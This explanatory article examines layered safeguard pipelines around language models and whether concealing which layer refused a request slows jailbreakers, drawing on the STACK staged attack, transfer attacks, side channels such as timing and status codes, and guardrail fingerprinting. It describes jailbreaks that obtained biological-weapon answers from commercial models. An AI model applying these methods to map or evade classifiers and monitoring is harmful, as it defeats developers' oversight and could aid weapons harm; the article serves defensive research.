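# Layered defences that make a language model's guardrails hard to map, and their limits

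## What a refusal tells an attacker, and what a layered defence can withhold

Companies that offer large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get the model to answer anyway, so developers have added checks around the model. Some are classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into harmful and harmless. Others monitor how an account behaves over days or weeks. The model and these checks together form a safeguard pipeline. Each check is a layer, and a layer outside the model that blocks requests or answers is a guardrail. Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. A harmful request has to get past every layer, so a weakness in one need not defeat the whole defence.

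An attacker who collects refusals can work out which layers a system has and roughly where each one stops letting requests through. This reconnaissance is useful because an attacker who knows which layer refused a request can work on that layer alone. Developers can try to withhold this information, but the benefit depends on how much each layer reveals and how independently the layers fail.

### One request through the pipeline

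Suppose someone asks for a dangerous laboratory protocol. An input classifier first scores the request, usually between 0 and 1, for how harmful it looks. The pipeline blocks any request that scores above a set threshold. This threshold determines the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier blocks and what it lets through. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, known as false positives, so developers cannot simply make it as strict as possible.

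If the request passes the input classifier, the model either declines or writes an answer, which an output classifier then scores. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against such pipelines, formalises this rule for a request q, a model m, an input classifier f_q with threshold t_q and an output classifier f_r with threshold t_r. The user receives m(q) only when f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r. Otherwise the user gets, for instance, an empty reply.

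Commercial products return more than that, and what they return depends on which layer refuses. When the model itself declines, the user reads a few sentences of prose. Anthropic also runs streaming classifiers, which check an answer while the model is producing it. When a classifier intervenes, the text breaks off, and a programmer using Anthropic's API receives a stop reason labelled "refusal" with a category and an explanation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. An earlier version of the page listed only the partial text and the stop reason. The added detail about why an answer was stopped is useful both to honest developers whose customers have run into a false positive and to attackers.

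OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests. According to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the user may see a notice and wait longer than usual before the product continues the answer or withholds it. OpenAI says the notice does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. But a user who sees the notice learns that the request triggered extra checks, even if the full answer follows.

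Account monitoring works more slowly, often through batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5, its 2025 model, by risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access once suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, and requests then fail with an error code that names the cyber policy. A company that has built an app on the model can lose all its access because of one customer. To avoid this, it can send a safety identifier, a stable label for each end user, which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends for tracing activity to one person. Anyone who receives a warning can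 appeal, and OpenAI distinguishes temporary suspensions from permanent closures.

### Four levels of feedback

McKenzie and colleagues classify attackers by two aspects of their access. Separability is the extent to which an attacker can access each component separately. Opacity is whether the attacker has access to a component's inner workings or only to its yes-or-no verdicts. Together, they give a rough ranking of how much an attacker may learn.

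A classifier's score is the most useful thing a refusal can reveal to an attacker. An attacker who changes a few words and sees the score fall from 0.93 to 0.88 learns that the change helped, even though the pipeline still blocked the request. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can also calculate which changes would lower the score fastest.

After the score, the next most revealing detail is which layer refused. Working this out is called layer attribution. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, the interface of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request. For GPT-5, an attacker could infer it from side channels, meaning timing, status codes or wording rather than the content of the answer. For example, a refusal can come back sooner if the input classifier blocks the request, because the model never runs. A refusal by the output classifier shows that the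 request has passed the input classifier and the model, whereas a refusal by the input classifier reveals nothing about how later layers would respond. The attacker therefore has to get past the layers from front to back. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from doing this on their own pipeline.

Some providers have offered a moderation service that anyone can query separately from the model. If the service resembles the classifier in the pipeline, an attacker can use it to practise evading that classifier without going through the other layers.

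With one-bit feedback, the attacker learns only whether the pipeline blocked the request. That is much less information than a score, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that needs only this bit from each query.

The attacker with the least information learns nothing before the real attempt. They can only prepare an attack on a substitute system and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Attackers are rarely this limited with public chatbots, since anyone with an account can send a request and see whether it gets an answer. A developer can get close to imposing this limit only by making trial queries so expensive or risky that the attacker has to do without them.

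### Three layers, 300 tries or a million

The value of reconnaissance lies in how it changes the attack that follows. Four quantities capture most of that change: the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer; the number of queries the attacker has to send; the money those queries cost; and the flags they raise with account monitoring. A piece of knowledge is as valuable as the difference in these quantities between an attacker who has it and one who does not, counting the queries, money and flags involved in acquiring it.

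A disguised request may get past every layer but produce an answer too vague to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues therefore graded each answer against the original, undisguised question, and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness grade towards the success rate.

Suppose a defence has three independent layers, each of which lets a random variation of a harmful request through once in 100 tries. One attacker can see which layer refused and can keep whatever has worked so far. This attacker needs about 100 tries to pass the first layer, then holds that part of the request fixed and needs about 100 more for each of the other two, for an average of 300 in total. Another attacker sees only the final result, so a single variation has to pass all three layers at once. That happens with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, so this attacker needs 1,000,000 tries on average. In general, with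 k layers that each pass a share p of variations, the first attacker needs k/p tries on average and the second needs 1/p^k.

Suppose also that a query costs one cent and that monitoring flags one request in a hundred. The attacker who sees each layer spends $3 and collects about three flags. The other attacker spends $10,000 and collects about 10,000 flags, enough to get any single account banned. If both have to stop after 300 queries, the first gets through about 58% of the time and the second about 0.03%.

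The figure of a million assumes that the layers fail independently, and real layers do not. Two classifiers tend to miss the same requests if they have similar training data or receive the same text. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues gave their pipeline's output classifier only the answer. A transcript classifier would have received the user's request as well, so wording that got past the input classifier might also have got past the transcript classifier. But some answers are hard to judge without the question, and McKenzie and colleagues expect real pipelines to include transcript classifiers for such cases.

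The table fixes the first layer's pass rate at 1 in 100 and varies how often each of the other two layers lets through a request that has passed the first. The left-hand column of figures shows the case where the layers are independent.

| What the attacker can see and keep | Later layers pass 1 in 100 | Later layers pass 1 in 10 | Later layers pass 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at every layer | 300 | 120 | 104 |
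| Progress at the first layer only | 10,100 | 200 | 104 |
| Only the final result | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 400 |

Concealment protects much less when the layers tend to miss the same attacks. If each later layer stops only half of what the first one missed, perfect concealment raises the number of tries an attacker needs from 104 to 400, which would barely change the attacker's bill. Partial feedback weakens concealment nearly as much. With independent layers, an attacker who can recognise a refusal by the first layer, but learns nothing about the others, needs 10,100 tries, so recognising that one refusal removes about 99% of the protection that hiding the layers offered.

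The example also assumes that a variation that passes a layer once will pass it again. If the pipeline treated the same request differently from one moment to the next, a variation might pass by luck, and the attacker would have to retest it before building on it. On the other hand, the example assumes that the attacker varies requests blindly, which skilled attackers don't do. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to any real system, but the distinction between adding and multiplying still applies.

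### Secrecy as a defence

A defence that works by keeping attackers ignorant conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography. It is one of six principles for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, and it says that a system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy who steals it causes no trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws on the 1883 text to argue more broadly that every secret in a security system is a place where it can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

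Safeguard pipelines fit this rule badly. A cipher key is drawn at random from an enormous range, and its owner can replace it instantly. A decision boundary is learned in training, so moving it substantially requires retraining, and every query reveals a little of it. Some secrets in a pipeline do resemble keys, such as a random choice made afresh for each request. Which layer refused a request is not that kind of secret, because once an attacker has learned to tell, the developer has to redesign the refusals.

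Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) raise further objections to secrecy in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a good design can make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find out how the system works. But they argue that relying on secrecy as the main protection is risky, gives the owner a false sense of safety, and keeps away outsiders who would have reported flaws.

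*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the last point mathematically. In the model, hackers choose which system to examine for flaws. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, and malicious ones exploit them. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill relative to the others who chose the same system. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers generally stand to gain more from a flaw, so more of them are willing to make the extra effort, while well-meaning hackers tend to choose open systems. When there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

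The result is a theorem about incentives, not a measurement, and it requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof does not carry over directly, though Park and Park believe the conclusion still holds in practice. They define openness broadly, to include published designs, payment for reports and a promise not to sue researchers. A developer could make refusals uninformative to the public and still show invited testers which layer caused the refusal. That would answer much of the objection, provided the developer actually invites them.

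Kerckhoffs's principle also permits secrecy. In a passage quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin advises designers to assume that the enemy knows the system in detail. He sees nothing wrong with still keeping it secret as one more hurdle, but warns against relying on that secrecy. He notes that British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine lost time because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

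How much a hidden defence hinders an attacker depends on how often the attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), a law professor's draft on when secrecy improves security, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but it does little against someone who can easily return, learn from each fall and tell others where it is. Jailbreaking allows all three, because queries are cheap, refusals arrive at once and people share prompts that work. Sharing does the most damage when the prompt is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, because everyone can then use what one person found.

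Swire's later *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* argues that disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties use a system and nobody can make sure that they all install the fix. The developer of a hosted model can change the pipeline for every user at once, so it loses less by not disclosing.

Swire also describes how a defender can put a returning attacker back in the position of a first-time attacker, by digging more pits and moving them unpredictably between attacks. Hidden cameras work even better against repeat attacks, because an intruder can come and go without learning where they are. Developers of language models have four designs with similar purposes.

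Defenders can hide which layer refused a request. To do this, McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the model itself write the refusals for the classifiers and running every request through all stages, even after one has flagged it. Defenders can also randomise answers, so that an attacker cannot easily tell progress from luck. They can separate the classifiers from the model, so that a trick that works on the model won't necessarily work on the classifiers, and keep those classifiers out of public reach. Or they can monitor sessions and accounts, which makes it risky for an attacker to probe the defences. Some providers, such as OpenAI, send a warning before cutting off access to give honest customers a chance to correct themselves, but this also reveals the monitoring to attackers.

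## FAR.AI's test pipeline: what knowing the refusing layer is worth

Commercial developers keep their safeguard pipelines closed, so outsiders can't easily measure how much an attacker gains from learning which layer refused. McKenzie and colleagues therefore built their own pipeline from openly available models and attacked it. Most of the researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Others work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funded the research.

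Ordinary attacks on FAR.AI's best pipeline failed every time on the most dangerous requests. When attackers could see which layer had blocked them, their attack succeeded 71% of the time. An attack developed on a substitute system succeeded 33% of the time. These two attacks differed in too many other ways for the gap between them to show how much knowing the layer helps.

### A pipeline that refuses one harmless request in seven

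The pipeline is built around Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers it learned in training. McKenzie and colleagues tried six models as the input and output classifiers around it. All six were smaller than Qwen3-14B, because companies want checks that are quick and cheap to run. Four were safeguard models, which developers such as Google and Meta train to recognise harmful text. The other two were general-purpose chat models, Google's Gemma 2 and a smaller Qwen3. The researchers gave these two a written instruction and a few worked examples, then asked whether a text was dangerous. The score was the probability that the chat model gave to "yes" rather than "no".

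To compare the six pipelines fairly, the researchers set each one's thresholds so that it refused 15% of harmless requests. They ran 4,000 such requests through the classifiers and the model. Among the pairs of thresholds that kept total refusals within that limit, they chose the pair for which the two classifiers refused the most similar shares. With Gemma 2 as the classifier, the pipeline blocked any request that scored above about 0.05 and any answer above about 0.01.

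The pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate McKenzie and colleagues call impractically high. It would probably have refused less everyday traffic, because some of the 4,000 requests came from a collection that models often refuse by mistake. Even so, such strict thresholds favour the defender. Other features of the test favour the attacker. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a summary of the work by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), notes that commercial classifiers are probably much larger and that the team did not generate training data on the scale that Anthropic did for its own. The success rates therefore apply only to this pipeline, and a commercial one could do better or worse.

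The main test set, ClearHarm, contains requests for help causing harm with various weapons. Its creators, several of whom also worked on the pipeline, left out dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses. A second set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests on a wider range of subjects, including fraud and disinformation, and many of them are dual-use. An attacker can reword a dual-use request so that both it and the answer look innocent. Some successful attacks on StrongREJECT therefore reflect the ambiguity of the request more than a flaw in the pipeline.

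The researchers first tried three existing attacks that do not adapt to the defence. The most effective overall was Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, which rewords each request in persuasive language. The researchers used it 40 times per request, and the table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

| Classifiers around Qwen3-14B | ClearHarm | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 65% |
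| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 47% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 41% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 24% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 12% |

Three of the four purpose-built safeguard models let through most of the ClearHarm requests. The best classifier was Gemma 2 given only instructions, which surprised the researchers because Google had made ShieldGemma by further training the same base model. None of the three attacks got any ClearHarm requests past the Gemma 2 pipeline.

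A score of zero may mean that a defence is strong or that the attacks were unsuited to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a related problem in testing a stack of seven defences. One guard model blocked so many attacks that success rates stayed near zero, so any prediction method that returned a number near zero would have seemed accurate. The experiment therefore included a version of the stack without that guard. McKenzie and colleagues instead kept their strongest classifier and designed an attack to suit it.

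### What the attacker can take apart

The strength of the attack the researchers could design depended on what they let the attacker see. They distinguish three degrees of separability. With fully separable access, the attacker can run each layer alone. With semi-separable access, the attacker has to send every request through the whole pipeline but can tell which layer blocked it. With inseparable access, the attacker sees only the pipeline's final output.

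Partial separability occurs when a company offers a classifier as a service, and trusted testers sometimes get something close to full separability. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without some guardrails, and switched off selected protections so that the testers could probe individual components. Full separability sounds unrealistic for an attacker, because someone who could run the unguarded model directly would have no reason to attack its classifiers. Defenders aim for inseparable access, but McKenzie and colleagues doubt that developers can fully achieve it. They point to RSA, a widely used encryption method, which other researchers attacked by measuring how long its computations took.

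Their other axis, opacity, runs from black-box access, where the attacker sees only yes-or-no verdicts, to white-box access, where the attacker also sees a classifier's scores. The researchers gave their main attacker semi-separable, black-box access, which Claude Opus 4 also offered at the time. Their other attacker had white-box access to a substitute pipeline and was supposed to have only inseparable, black-box access to the target.

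### The staged attack and the transfer attack

The staged attack, which gives the STACK paper its name, finds a way past each layer separately and combines the results in one request. The attacker saw only whether each attempt got through and, if it didn't, which layer had stopped it. Using 40 rewordings of each ClearHarm request, the attack obtained a harmful answer for 71% of the requests.

That was the best of four combinations that McKenzie and colleagues tested in full. The others did worse, although each of their parts had worked well against its own layer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three other guarded models and with StrongREJECT, the success rate always stayed above 30%.

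The input classifier scored one plain ClearHarm request at 1.0000. Persuasive rewording lowered the score only to 0.9998, which is why the ordinary attack failed. The staged version scored 0.014, below the threshold of about 0.05. The attacker never saw these scores and worked only from yes-or-no verdicts.

The best combination did almost as well with the classifiers running as without them, so the classifiers were hardly stopping it. Most of its failures came from the model, because the material added to get past the classifiers distracted Qwen3-14B and made its answers less helpful or off-topic. The ordinary attack had succeeded 99% of the time against the model alone, so the pipeline still gave some protection even against an attack that got past its classifiers.

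The search took 507 hours on H100s, Nvidia processors for data centres, and cost about $1,000, not counting the considerable cost of finding settings that worked. On a commercial service, the number of queries would matter most. McKenzie and colleagues don't report it, but the size of their search implies roughly ten million queries, and more than 300,000 for just one run against each classifier. At one cent per query, the whole search would cost about $100,000, and the single runs about $3,000. Nearly all of those queries would have been harmful requests, which account monitoring is meant to detect.

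For the transfer attack, the researchers used their own substitute pipeline to develop material for getting past the classifiers, then used that material on the target. The substitute's classifiers were Qwen3 models with much simpler instructions than the target's Gemma 2 classifiers had. The attack took 15 hours of H100 time, which cost about $30, and sent the target 40 queries for each harmful request. It succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm.

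### Why 71% against 33% does not price the secret

Attackers who couldn't see which layer had refused a request succeeded less than half as often as those who could. The two attacks also differed in the other ways listed in the table, so hiding the layer may not account for the whole drop.

| | Staged attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Signal during the search | Yes or no from the target's layers | Numerical scores from the attacker's own classifiers |
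| Computing | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| Queries to the target | Roughly ten million (an estimate) | 40 per harmful request, plus checks on single classifiers |
| Success on ClearHarm | 71% | 33% |

The transfer attacker had about one thirty-fourth of the computing time. A larger search on the substitute, or on several substitutes, might have produced material that transferred better. In that case, 33% understates what an attacker could do without knowing the layer.

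But the transfer attacker also had help that a real one would lack. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best material by testing it on the target's individual classifiers. An attacker facing hidden layers would have to test pairs, one item for the input classifier and one for the output classifier, against the whole pipeline. The researchers had run ten searches for each classifier, which gives up to 100 pairs. Trying every pair with 40 rewordings of a single request would take 4,000 queries. An attacker who dropped weak pairs early would need fewer, but 40 queries per request is still too low an estimate for someone who starts without access to the separate classifiers.

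These two errors have opposite effects, and the published results don't show which is larger. A fair test would run the same attack on the same pipeline with the same number of queries, once with the refusing layer labelled and once without. McKenzie and colleagues did not run that test. They also did not test an attacker who cannot see the layers but keeps querying the target and learns from its yes-or-no replies, as in the automated attack by Davies and colleagues. Such an attacker could well do better than one who prepares the whole attack elsewhere.

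In their summary, McKenzie and colleagues call knowledge of the blocking layer critical to the staged attack. The attack as they designed it does depend on the attacker knowing which layer is blocking, because it works through the layers from front to back. But the transfer result suggests that an attacker without this knowledge could still achieve a success rate above 0%, even allowing for the help in choosing the material.

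McKenzie and colleagues expect their transfer attack to fail against streaming classifiers. The transferred material worked only because their own output classifier waited for the complete answer. A streaming classifier would reach the harmful part first and could stop the answer there. The 33% is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's products, which use streaming classifiers. The researchers do not apply this limit to the staged attack.

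Streaming also has drawbacks for the defender. The user may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it, and could piece together much of the rest from several attempts. An answer that breaks off halfway also makes it obvious to the user that an output check stopped it.

### What Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 gave away

In both commercial pipelines, McKenzie and colleagues attributed an immediate block to the input classifier and a refusal in prose to the model. If an answer stopped midway or the system began blocking later requests, they inferred that an output check had caught the answer.

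The researchers used this knowledge to look for a separate weakness in each layer of Claude Opus 4. The resulting universal jailbreak obtained harmful answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all of them when another language model could reword the questions. Automated search alone had failed against Anthropic's input classifier because the classifier blocked every variation, which left the search no partial success to build on until manual testing found an unreliable way through. The researchers say their volume of harmful queries would have got their account banned if Anthropic had not approved the work.

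The researchers also obtained harmful biological answers from GPT-5, though they report no success rate. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the conversation only after the user had received the complete answer, then blocked later harmful answers sooner. Monitoring of this kind can limit how many answers an attacker collects under one identity, but does not prevent the first. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

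Since then, Anthropic has made refusals more informative by adding the category and explanation. As in 2025, it uses different formats for classifier refusals, failed validation and the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the category on its newer models can be one of five: cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. The reply also shows whether the model had produced any text before the classifier blocked it.

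According to a billing guide from Anthropic, however, the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as the classifiers' refusals. Even then, developers can tell from the named category which classifier blocked a request. This is useful to honest developers because Anthropic can automatically pass a refused request to another of its models, chosen according to the category.

Anthropic charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Customers pay for refusals in biology, competing AI development and reasoning extraction even when the model has written nothing. Anthropic measures few false positives in these areas, so honest customers should seldom pay for a mistake. Cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output are still free. All refusals count towards a customer's request limit.

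OpenAI's extra checks still give a signal because they cause a delay. But OpenAI can hold back a streamed answer until the check is complete, so that a half-finished answer doesn't give another signal. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain may receive the cyber-policy error for a single suspicious request, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer.

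A pipeline can name the category behind a classifier's refusal and still be expensive to defeat. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 is one of the models whose classifier refusals name a category, but the test did not isolate the effect of that disclosure.

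### Closing the leaks

If a classifier always refuses with the same sentence, an attacker can easily tell its refusals from those of a model that words each one afresh. McKenzie and colleagues recommend having the guarded model write the classifiers' refusals, which removes the fixed wording, but an attacker who compares many refusals may still find subtle differences.

The rest of the reply has to match too, including its status code and stop reason. Billing can also reveal which layer refused. If a service charges for the text of a model's refusal but not for a classifier's, an attacker can tell that a free refusal came from the classifier, whatever its wording. Uniform refusals also deprive honest developers of information they use to correct a false positive or retry a request elsewhere.

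McKenzie and colleagues also want every request to run through all stages, which closes part of the timing leak. Suppose each classifier takes a tenth of a second, a refusal by the model takes one second and a full answer takes 20. If the pipeline stops at the first block, a block by the input classifier takes 0.1 seconds, a refusal by the model takes 1.2 and a block by the output classifier takes 20.2. If every stage always runs, a request that the model would have answered takes 20.2 seconds whichever classifier blocks it, so the attacker can no longer tell from the timing which one did.

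But the attacker can still distinguish 1.2 seconds from 20.2, and so learn whether the model was willing to answer. Asking the model for a replacement refusal would add about another second, which could also reveal the classifier. In their summary, McKenzie and colleagues set a stricter goal of consistent response times for every type of refusal. A developer could achieve this by delaying the faster refusals, but people whose harmless requests are refused would then wait 20 seconds to find out. The developer would also pay for answers that nobody reads, although blocked requests should be rare enough in normal traffic to keep that cost small.

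Neither measure works well with streaming. Once the first half of an answer is on the screen, the pipeline can't replace it with an ordinary refusal. A developer who wants to hide the output classifier must hold back text until the check finishes, which loses much of streaming's speed.

Uniform refusals and equal timing do little against a transfer attack, because the attacker develops it on a different system. McKenzie and colleagues consider transfer harder to prevent. They advise developers to keep their classifiers and any closely related models private, rather than release them as open-weight models or offer them through a moderation service, so that attackers have no good substitute to practise on.

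Privacy alone would not have protected McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline, since the attack transferred from Qwen3 classifiers to Gemma 2 classifiers with different instructions. But both were general-purpose models that anyone can download, and neither was specially trained for the task. The researchers therefore also recommend making the private classifier distinctive, by training it on data that outsiders don't have or by starting from an unreleased model. They did not test how far this would lower the 33%. Under this advice, a company could still sell a moderation service, but it would need a substantially different classifier for its own pipeline.

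## Nine guardrail systems: whether similar refusals hide the layer

McKenzie and colleagues recommended making all refusals alike, but they did not test whether outsiders could still tell them apart. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) came closer to testing this in *Behind the Refusal*. They set up 162 AI systems with guardrails. From the replies alone, they detected a guardrail every time and could nearly always tell its blocks from the model's own refusals. However, the guardrails seem to have been only partly disguised, so the result is little evidence of what outsiders could detect if a developer hid everything.

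Peter Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and the founder of Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, according to SecurityBrief US. Mindgard's *Guardrails* describes a command in the company's product that looks for a guardrail and then offers to identify it with about 120 more prompts. Mindgard therefore benefits if customers believe that outsiders can easily find hidden guardrails.

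### How 40 prompts reveal a guardrail

The 162 configurations combine nine guardrail systems, six ways of presenting a block and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also tested systems without a guardrail as controls. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about the system beforehand and sees only what its API returns.

Each run used 40 prompts, according to *Behind the Refusal* (2026), Mindgard's summary of the study. Ten were harmless and showed how the system normally replies. The other 30 were malicious, with ten each for toxic content, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that a model will read. The researchers designed the malicious prompts to trigger a guardrail without making the model itself refuse, because its refusals would have blurred the comparison.

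They then compared the replies to harmless and malicious prompts. They recorded the status codes, headers and reply structure from HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests. They searched the wording for explicit mentions of blocking and for recurring sentences. They also measured the total response time and estimated the time per token (a word or part of a word).

A small number of prompts is enough because a guardrail tends to present every block in the same way. Suppose ten harmless prompts all return status code 200 (success) and ten jailbreak prompts all return an error. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 20 replies, a split this clean would occur about once in 92,000 trials. The researchers used Fisher's exact test to calculate this kind of probability for features that fall into categories. For continuous measurements such as time, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov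 test, which measures the widest gap between two distributions.

The combined method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms on the controls. HTTP signals alone detected it in 67%, because some ways of presenting a block left no visible trace in them. That figure would fit four of the six presentations being visible in HTTP. A language model asked to judge from the text of the replies detected 86% of the guardrails, but it also reported a guardrail in 33% of the controls. If there was just one control for each of the three models, that 33% was a single mistake, and the combined method's lack of false alarms also rests on only three cases.

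Large developers' use of guardrails is hardly a secret, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe theirs publicly. An attacker gains more from learning which refusals come from a guardrail than from learning that one exists.

### What an F1 score of 98% means

The researchers used the 40 prompts to record which combination of signals accompanied each guardrail's blocks. They called each combination a fingerprint and used the fingerprints to sort refusals of 100 new prompts into guardrail blocks and model refusals, with an average F1 score of 98%.

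F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of refusals labelled as guardrail blocks that were blocks. Recall, R, is the share of real blocks that received the label. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. If the guardrail produced 50 of 100 refusals, and the attacker labels 50 as blocks and gets 49 of them right, then precision, recall and F1 are all 98%.

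A score of 98% is less impressive if nearly all the refusals were blocks. Labelling every refusal a block gives perfect recall, and would score 67% if half the refusals were blocks and 95% if 90% were. Mindgard does not report the proportion. But the fingerprints perfectly separated blocks from other refusals for five of the nine guardrails, which labelling everything a block could not have done. If the 98% is a simple average over the nine, the other four averaged roughly 95%.

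Errors this rare would barely slow an attacker down, because the attacker can resend any request whose result is in doubt. In the earlier example of three independent layers, an attacker who could see each layer needed an average of 300 tries instead of a million, so 40 more queries to learn what a block looks like would be very few compared with the tries saved.

That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because each configuration had only one guardrail. The study measured whether an outsider can tell a guardrail from a model, but an attacker facing two classifiers would also want to know which one blocked the request. Mindgard notes that several defences may give similar responses, making it hard to tell which one acted.

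The study also leaves open how well a thorough disguise would work. Mindgard reports that the method recovered all six expected fingerprints, so each presentation apparently left some identifying signal. Its summary mentions no configuration that hid the HTTP, wording and timing signals at once. If none did, the study shows that hiding some of the signals is not enough, but not that hiding all of them would fail.

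### Status codes and headers

A developer can close the HTTP leak by giving every refusal the same status code, headers and fields, including the reported number of tokens. This takes almost no computation and adds no delay. The main drawback is that honest customers lose information, and Anthropic has chosen to keep its classifier refusals labelled.

The combined method detected the guardrail in every configuration, including the one-third that HTTP signals alone missed, so hiding those signals did not protect the systems in the study. Mindgard found HTTP and wording to be the most reliable signals, so a developer who stops status codes from revealing the guardrail would also have to change the wording of refusals.

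### Wording

If the guarded model writes the guardrail's refusals, each block requires another call to the model. If the model sees the blocked request, it may answer part of it, so the developer has to check the replacement too. Without the request, it may write a refusal that is noticeably vaguer than one that mentions the subject.

The developer could instead replace the model's own refusals with the guardrail's fixed sentence. This needs no extra writing, but the pipeline has to recognise when the model has refused. Any refusal it misses would reach the user in the model's own words and reveal its source. Users would also lose the explanations and safer suggestions that a model can include when it declines.

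Neither change hides which requests get refused. Hackett and Garraghan's method also recovered the categories of content that each guardrail blocks, and these broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. AP-Test, a method described by Yang (2026), identified which of four open-source guardrails was in use, without error in several scenarios. An attacker who knows which guardrail is in use can download it and practise on the copy, however closely the refusals match.

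### Timing

Timing was a weaker signal in the study. An early block is quick, but so is a short answer from an unguarded model, and malicious prompts sometimes led to short answers. Timing therefore produced false alarms and mainly supported the other signals. It could be more useful to an attacker once a developer has removed those other signals.

The developer can either run the skipped stages or fake the time they would take. Running every request through every stage, as McKenzie and colleagues suggest, takes more computation, and how much more depends on the guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one built to answer within 100 milliseconds. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a comparison of commercial and open guardrails, found much slower ones, including Nvidia's toolkit NeMo Guardrails, which took about one second on average. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, every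 guardrail in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is another call to a language model.

GOV.UK's developers could combine several of these checks into one call. *Output guardrails* lists savings in time, tokens and money, but also less transparency and a greater risk of failure because the prompt is complex. An outsider would have fewer separate timings to compare, but the operator would find it harder to see which rule had caused a block.

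Delaying a fast reply to hide a timing difference takes less computation than doing the extra work. *Mirage* (2026) applies this idea to a different timing leak. Providers save work by storing the computation for text that many requests share, so an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. The proposed defence still uses the stored computation but delays the reply until it looks as though the server had started from scratch. In the worst case, users wait as long as they would have without the stored computation, but the provider still does less work.

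A pipeline could delay refusals in the same way, for instance by sending both the input classifier's blocks and the model's own refusals after five seconds. This would not hide an output classifier that acts only after 20 seconds.

A fixed delay also has to be long enough to cover slow checks, or they will stand out. The guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* completed 90% of checks in under 100 milliseconds at every load tested, but the slowest 1% took longer than that at 30 requests a second. Refusal length also matters, because Hackett and Garraghan's method estimates time per token. If every refusal arrives after five seconds, a 20-token guardrail refusal takes 0.25 seconds per token and a 100-token model refusal takes 0.05.

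*Isonomy* (2026), another paper on timing leaks from stored computation, offers a way to measure what remains, which could be applied to refusals. If guardrail blocks and model refusals are equally common, an attacker who guesses the source of a refusal from one response time will be right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. The value of ε ranges from 0, when the response times look identical and the attacker is right half the time, to 1, when they never overlap and the attacker can always be right.

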